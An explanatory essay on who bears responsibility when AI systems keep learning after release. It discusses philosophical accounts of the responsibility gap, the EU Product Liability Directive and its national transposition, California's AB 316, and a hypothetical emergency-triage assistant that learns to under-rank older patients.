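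Matthias then argues that people often can't supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack or works too fast for them. In his view, society won't give these machines up either, because fixed programs can't handle the same tasks. He concludes that people have to choose between blaming somebody for events that nobody controlled and accepting that nobody is responsible.

Later experiments support his claim about foresight. In one, Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent suddenly became unsafe. His claim about control is weaker. A developer can't choose each thing a system learns, but it does choose the reward, the limits on updates, the amount of testing and whether the system learns at all.

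### Does the gap exist?

One reply is that the developer can be held accountable for releasing an unpredictable learner. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter. He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly guarantees nothing about any one of them. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. If a developer supplies a learning system to 1,000 hospitals, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of learning something dangerous, the developer can't know which hospitals will have a problem, but it should expect about ten to have one each year. Drug companies are in the same position with rare side effects, and people still expect them to warn patients, watch for harm and pay compensation. But this reply doesn't explain why a developer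 that took every reasonable precaution would deserve blame as well as having to pay.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that learning machines create no responsibility gap. He thinks the argument for a gap depends on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Holding someone responsible can mean judging what an action reveals about them, asking them for reasons or imposing a penalty, and people can use one of these practices where another doesn't fit. A hospital that couldn't have foreseen a harm can still owe the patient an explanation and a change of procedure. Tigard also thinks people could hold a machine accountable in a limited sense, for instance by correcting it. That may improve the machine, but it is unlikely to satisfy a patient who wants somebody to acknowledge a wrong.

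Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also philosophers, accept that there is a problem but divide it into four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what happened, to themselves or to those affected.
- In a public accountability gap, a public body can't give citizens the explanation it owes them.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise what they ought to prevent, or lack the ability or motivation to prevent it.

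Distinguishing the four gaps is useful because one remedy rarely closes them all. A patient can receive compensation without an explanation, and people can use a detailed log to explain a harm for which nobody deserves blame. Continual learning particularly affects the gap in active responsibility, because a support worker who edits a reply may not know that the system will learn from the edit.

### Blaming the nearest human

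In practice, people may blame the wrong person for an accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

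One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots put the plane into a stall. They made serious errors, but automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and Elish argues that public accounts gave this too little attention.

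Continual learning makes unfair blame more likely. After an accident, a supervisor whose understanding of the system is out of date still looks like the person who could have prevented it. The company can also blame staff for teaching the system badly, even if nobody told them that it was learning from their corrections.

### How the new EU liability rules treat learning

European product law avoids much of the dispute about blame because manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, a rule called strict liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December because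 the original text left products first sold that day under neither the old law nor the new one.

Under Article 7 of the European Union text, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, which guides courts but is not binding like the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is close to the philosophical reply that release is the act for which the manufacturer is responsible.

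The Directive also defines control differently from Matthias, for whom it depends on being able to predict what the machine will do. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it can supply software updates. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can update its product may therefore be liable for what the product learned after the sale, even if the developer could not have predicted it.

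Ampovska's *From user to manufacturer* reports a more pessimistic view, that the opaque reasoning of an autonomous medical system could fall outside the manufacturer's control and leave patients without a claim. This is unlikely as long as the manufacturer can still send updates, because the definition of control doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the reasoning. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, also treats control as the crucial factor. However, he would apply the provision on learning only to generative AI, because he says other systems don't change after release. He is mistaken about the technology, since Lyft's matching algorithm learns from its results even though it generates no text, and many generative models are frozen.

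Manufacturers still have one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available throughout the time it controlled the product. The test is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it didn't look. A developer could plausibly use this defence for a completely new kind of failure, but would struggle to use it for the loss of refusals, which researchers have described and know how to measure.

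Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and damage to data they don't use for work at all. They can't claim for purely financial loss, so Matthias's executive would get nothing for the missed meeting. They also can't claim for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, although other laws may cover these.

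### Who has to prove what

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They often have little hope of proving this when the company holds all the technical records. Article 9 of the European Union Directive therefore lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.

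A further presumption seems well suited to learning systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says the claimant needn't explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut all these presumptions with its own evidence.

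### Differences between countries

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least four of the 27 states have finished. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, though the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company.

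The national laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. The Finnish and Swedish proposals also set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for easing the burden of proof, which may conflict with the Directive.

Claims against the organisations that use AI depend mostly on fault and therefore on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly sets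 duties for companies and doesn't give an injured patient a general right to compensation. In Italy, a national decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly from liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

Britain may follow the EU on strict liability. Its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

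### California's AB 316 and the first lawsuits

California law addresses the responsibility gap more directly. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by saying that its assistant taught itself the harmful behaviour.

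AB 316 bars defendants from using the machine's autonomy as an excuse, but it doesn't make anybody liable by itself. The injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault. For example, a developer could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the system learned, and a court would have to decide.

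No court appears to have published a judgment yet that depends on what a system learned after release. The closest claim may be the one Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI in California in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Their complaint alleges that design features of GPT-4o made him dependent on ChatGPT, including its memory, which kept personal details from earlier conversations. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and pointed to misuse of the product. The complaint is mainly about how OpenAI designed the product, so even a ruling for the parents might not decide who is accountable when a system learns harmful behavior that nobody designed.

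### A triage assistant that learned the wrong lesson

In a hypothetical emergency department, an assistant ranks arriving patients by urgency and learns from clinicians' overrides of its rankings. On crowded nights, clinicians often move patients over 75 with vague symptoms, such as weakness or nausea, down the queue, because beds are short and most of these patients can safely wait. The software records the new ranking but not the reason. Over six months, the assistant learns to rank such patients lower even when the department is quiet. An 81-year-old woman then arrives feeling weak and nauseated, and the assistant ranks her as able to wait. The doctor on duty accepts the ranking. The woman is having a heart attack, and a three-hour delay leaves her with permanent damage.

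Suppose the department sees 400 such patients a month. At release, the assistant ranked 120 of them (30%) as urgent. Six months later, it ranks 72 (18%) as urgent.

The doctor on duty could hardly have noticed the change. In a shift with five of these patients, the assistant would on average have ranked 1.5 as urgent at release and 0.9 now. The doctor still controlled the final decision and could have examined the patient sooner. Blame would be fair if the patient's symptoms should have alarmed any competent doctor regardless of the ranking, but much less fair if the doctor had 30 people waiting and relied on the assistant as the hospital intended. Automation bias makes such reliance more likely.

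The assistant learned from the clinicians' overrides, but each clinician controlled only their own. If 60 clinicians made 900 overrides in six months, each made 15 on average, and many of those were reasonable at the time. Whether the clinicians could have foreseen the result depends on whether anyone had told them that the assistant would learn from a decision about beds as if it were a decision about medical urgency.

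The hospital could have seen the problem in its monthly figures. With 400 patients, the number of urgent rankings typically varies by about nine through chance, so a fall of 48 is clearly too large to be chance. But if the decline was steady, each month's figure was only about eight lower than the last, and a manager comparing consecutive months could have missed it. The hospital needed figures going back to release, broken down by age. It also controlled what it told staff about overrides and, if the product allowed, whether learning was on.

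The developer had the most control. It chose to train the system on overrides, didn't ask clinicians to give a reason for them and set no limit on how far one group's rankings could move. It may not have foreseen exactly what the system would learn, but its engineers would have seen within a few nights in a busy emergency department that staff change rankings for reasons other than urgency.

### The triage case under EU law

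Suppose the developer first sold the assistant in 2027, in a country that has adopted the European Union Directive, and can still update it. The patient has a strong claim against the developer and needn't prove that it was careless. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. Under Article 13 of the Directive, it can't use the clinicians' contribution to the harm to reduce her compensation. A contract that shifts liability to the hospital doesn't affect her rights either. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect would probably fail, since a simple count by age would have revealed it. She would still have to establish that earlier treatment would have limited the damage, though a presumption might help her. Other older patients who waited too long but came to no harm would have no claim under the Directive.

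The hospital and its clinicians are users of the product, so their liability depends on national rules, which usually require fault. The hospital may be at fault for never comparing the assistant's rankings with those it gave at release. A court would judge the doctor by what a competent doctor would have done with the same information. In many countries, the hospital or its insurer would pay for the doctor's mistake, though the doctor might still face a professional inquiry.

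The hospital could become strictly liable as a manufacturer if its own engineers retrained the assistant without the developer's permission. Article 8(2) treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, as its manufacturer. Ampovska contrasts retraining an algorithm, which may count as substantial modification, with using it for an unapproved purpose, which doesn't alter the product. A doctor who retrained the system personally could also be strictly liable. Ordinary overrides don't fit Article 8(2) well, because the developer built the assistant to learn from them.

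It remains unclear when retraining is outside the manufacturer's control. If the power to send updates is enough, as Article 4(5) suggests, a developer that never agreed to the hospital's retraining might still control the product. The patient could try to claim against both the developer and the hospital, but a court would have to decide which of them counts as the manufacturer of the altered version.

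### The records an investigator would need

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that harm from a learning system can come from its original training, what it learned in use, or the interaction between the two. An investigator can separate these causes only if someone kept the right records.

| Record | What it could show in the triage case |
|---|---|
| The release checkpoint and the one in use that night | Whether learning changed this patient's ranking |
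| Stored memory, instructions and settings at that moment | Whether the cause lay outside the weights |
| A dated log of updates | When the rankings of older patients began to fall |
| The source of each override, with the time and reason | Whether staff were judging urgency or saving beds |
| Test results and alarms | What the developer and the hospital knew, and when |
| The doctor's screen and actions | Whether the doctor had a fair chance to notice |

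The investigator would first run the patient's details through both checkpoints. If the release version ranks her as urgent and the later one doesn't, the error came from what the system learned after release. If both rank her low, the fault was already there at release. Retraining a copy without the overrides from crowded nights would then test whether those overrides were the cause.

Removing overrides one at a time would probably show no effect, because if the system learned the same thing from 300 of them, 299 would remain after any one was removed. The overrides can therefore have caused the harm together even though no single clinician's decision made a difference, which is a good reason not to search the log for a staff member to blame.

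Keeping every version can be expensive for a large model that changes quickly. Saving a 140-gigabyte checkpoint every five hours for ten years would produce 17,520 checkpoints, or about 2.5 petabytes. A developer could instead save checkpoints only occasionally, but it would then have to keep the training examples and any other data needed to recreate the versions in between.

The records may also belong to several companies. A&O Shearman explains that the German act allows a court to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. But a supplier may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if it withholds evidence, the court doesn't presume that the product was defective.

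### When evidence conflicts with privacy

Most of these records contain health data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and often lets people have their data erased. The Product Liability Directive leaves those rules in place. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but a hospital can't know in advance which patients will sue. A patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The overall limit is ten years from the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Once the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems apply, those systems' automatic logs will have to be kept for at least six months.

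Deleting old checkpoints early could help a defendant. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that lawfully deleted its checkpoints may have nothing to disclose. The patient could still rely on the presumption for cases of excessive difficulty, but she would have to show, without the best evidence, that a defect was likely. A product that lacks the logging functions required by safety law is presumed defective. This gives developers some reason to keep records, but it won't help much until the AI Act's logging duties apply.

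Preserving evidence for a lawsuit can conflict with deleting data. In May 2025, the US court hearing the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs, including conversations that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty under the order to keep new conversations ended that September.

Records about staff need protection too. If every override carries a clinician's name, clinicians may stop correcting the assistant for fear of later blame, and patients would lose a safeguard. A hospital could store codes instead of names, keep the key to those codes separately and use it only in a serious investigation. It could delete detailed records on a schedule but keep everything relevant once somebody reports an injury. It could keep monthly totals by age group indefinitely. Those totals reveal very little about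 any one patient, and in the triage case they would have been enough to expose the fault.

### Questions for the courts

Courts will have to decide how safe a learning product must be. Izquierdo Grau describes two tests that legal scholars have proposed. The first is whether the product's ability to learn substantially reduces risk compared with a human doing the same job. The second is whether the manufacturer could have avoided the harm with a reasonable alternative. The triage assistant might pass the first test if it ranked patients better than nurses did overall, despite its errors with older people. It would probably fail the second, because asking clinicians to give a reason for each override would have taken little effort. The second test suits learning systems better, because a system can perform well on average while treating one group badly.

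The ten-year limit may also bar some claims. If the assistant came onto the market in 2027 and learned its faulty behaviour in 2036, a patient harmed in 2038 would normally be too late to claim. The period restarts after a substantial modification, which can result from continuous learning. But the AI Act does not count planned learning as a substantial modification, and the Directive generally follows the definitions in product safety law. A broad change plan could therefore prevent the period from restarting. Izquierdo Grau considers the fixed limit a poor fit for products that keep changing, although he accepts that many will be obsolete within ten years.

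It is also uncertain how the rules apply to advice. The Directive covers AI systems but excludes mere information, and Izquierdo Grau considers a chatbot that gives medical advice to a user with a fever a contentious case. Agents raise a related problem under the AI Act. The Act's rule on changes of purpose assumes that somebody made a deliberate choice, so CERRE asks who is responsible when a general-purpose agent starts high-risk work that no operator assigned to it.

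The Directive offers the least help when a model learns on its user's own computer. The original developer may be unable to update that copy, and so may have no control over it in the Directive's sense. The Directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. If such a copy injured somebody, the victim might have to sue the user under national fault rules, and the user may not have known what the copy had learned.
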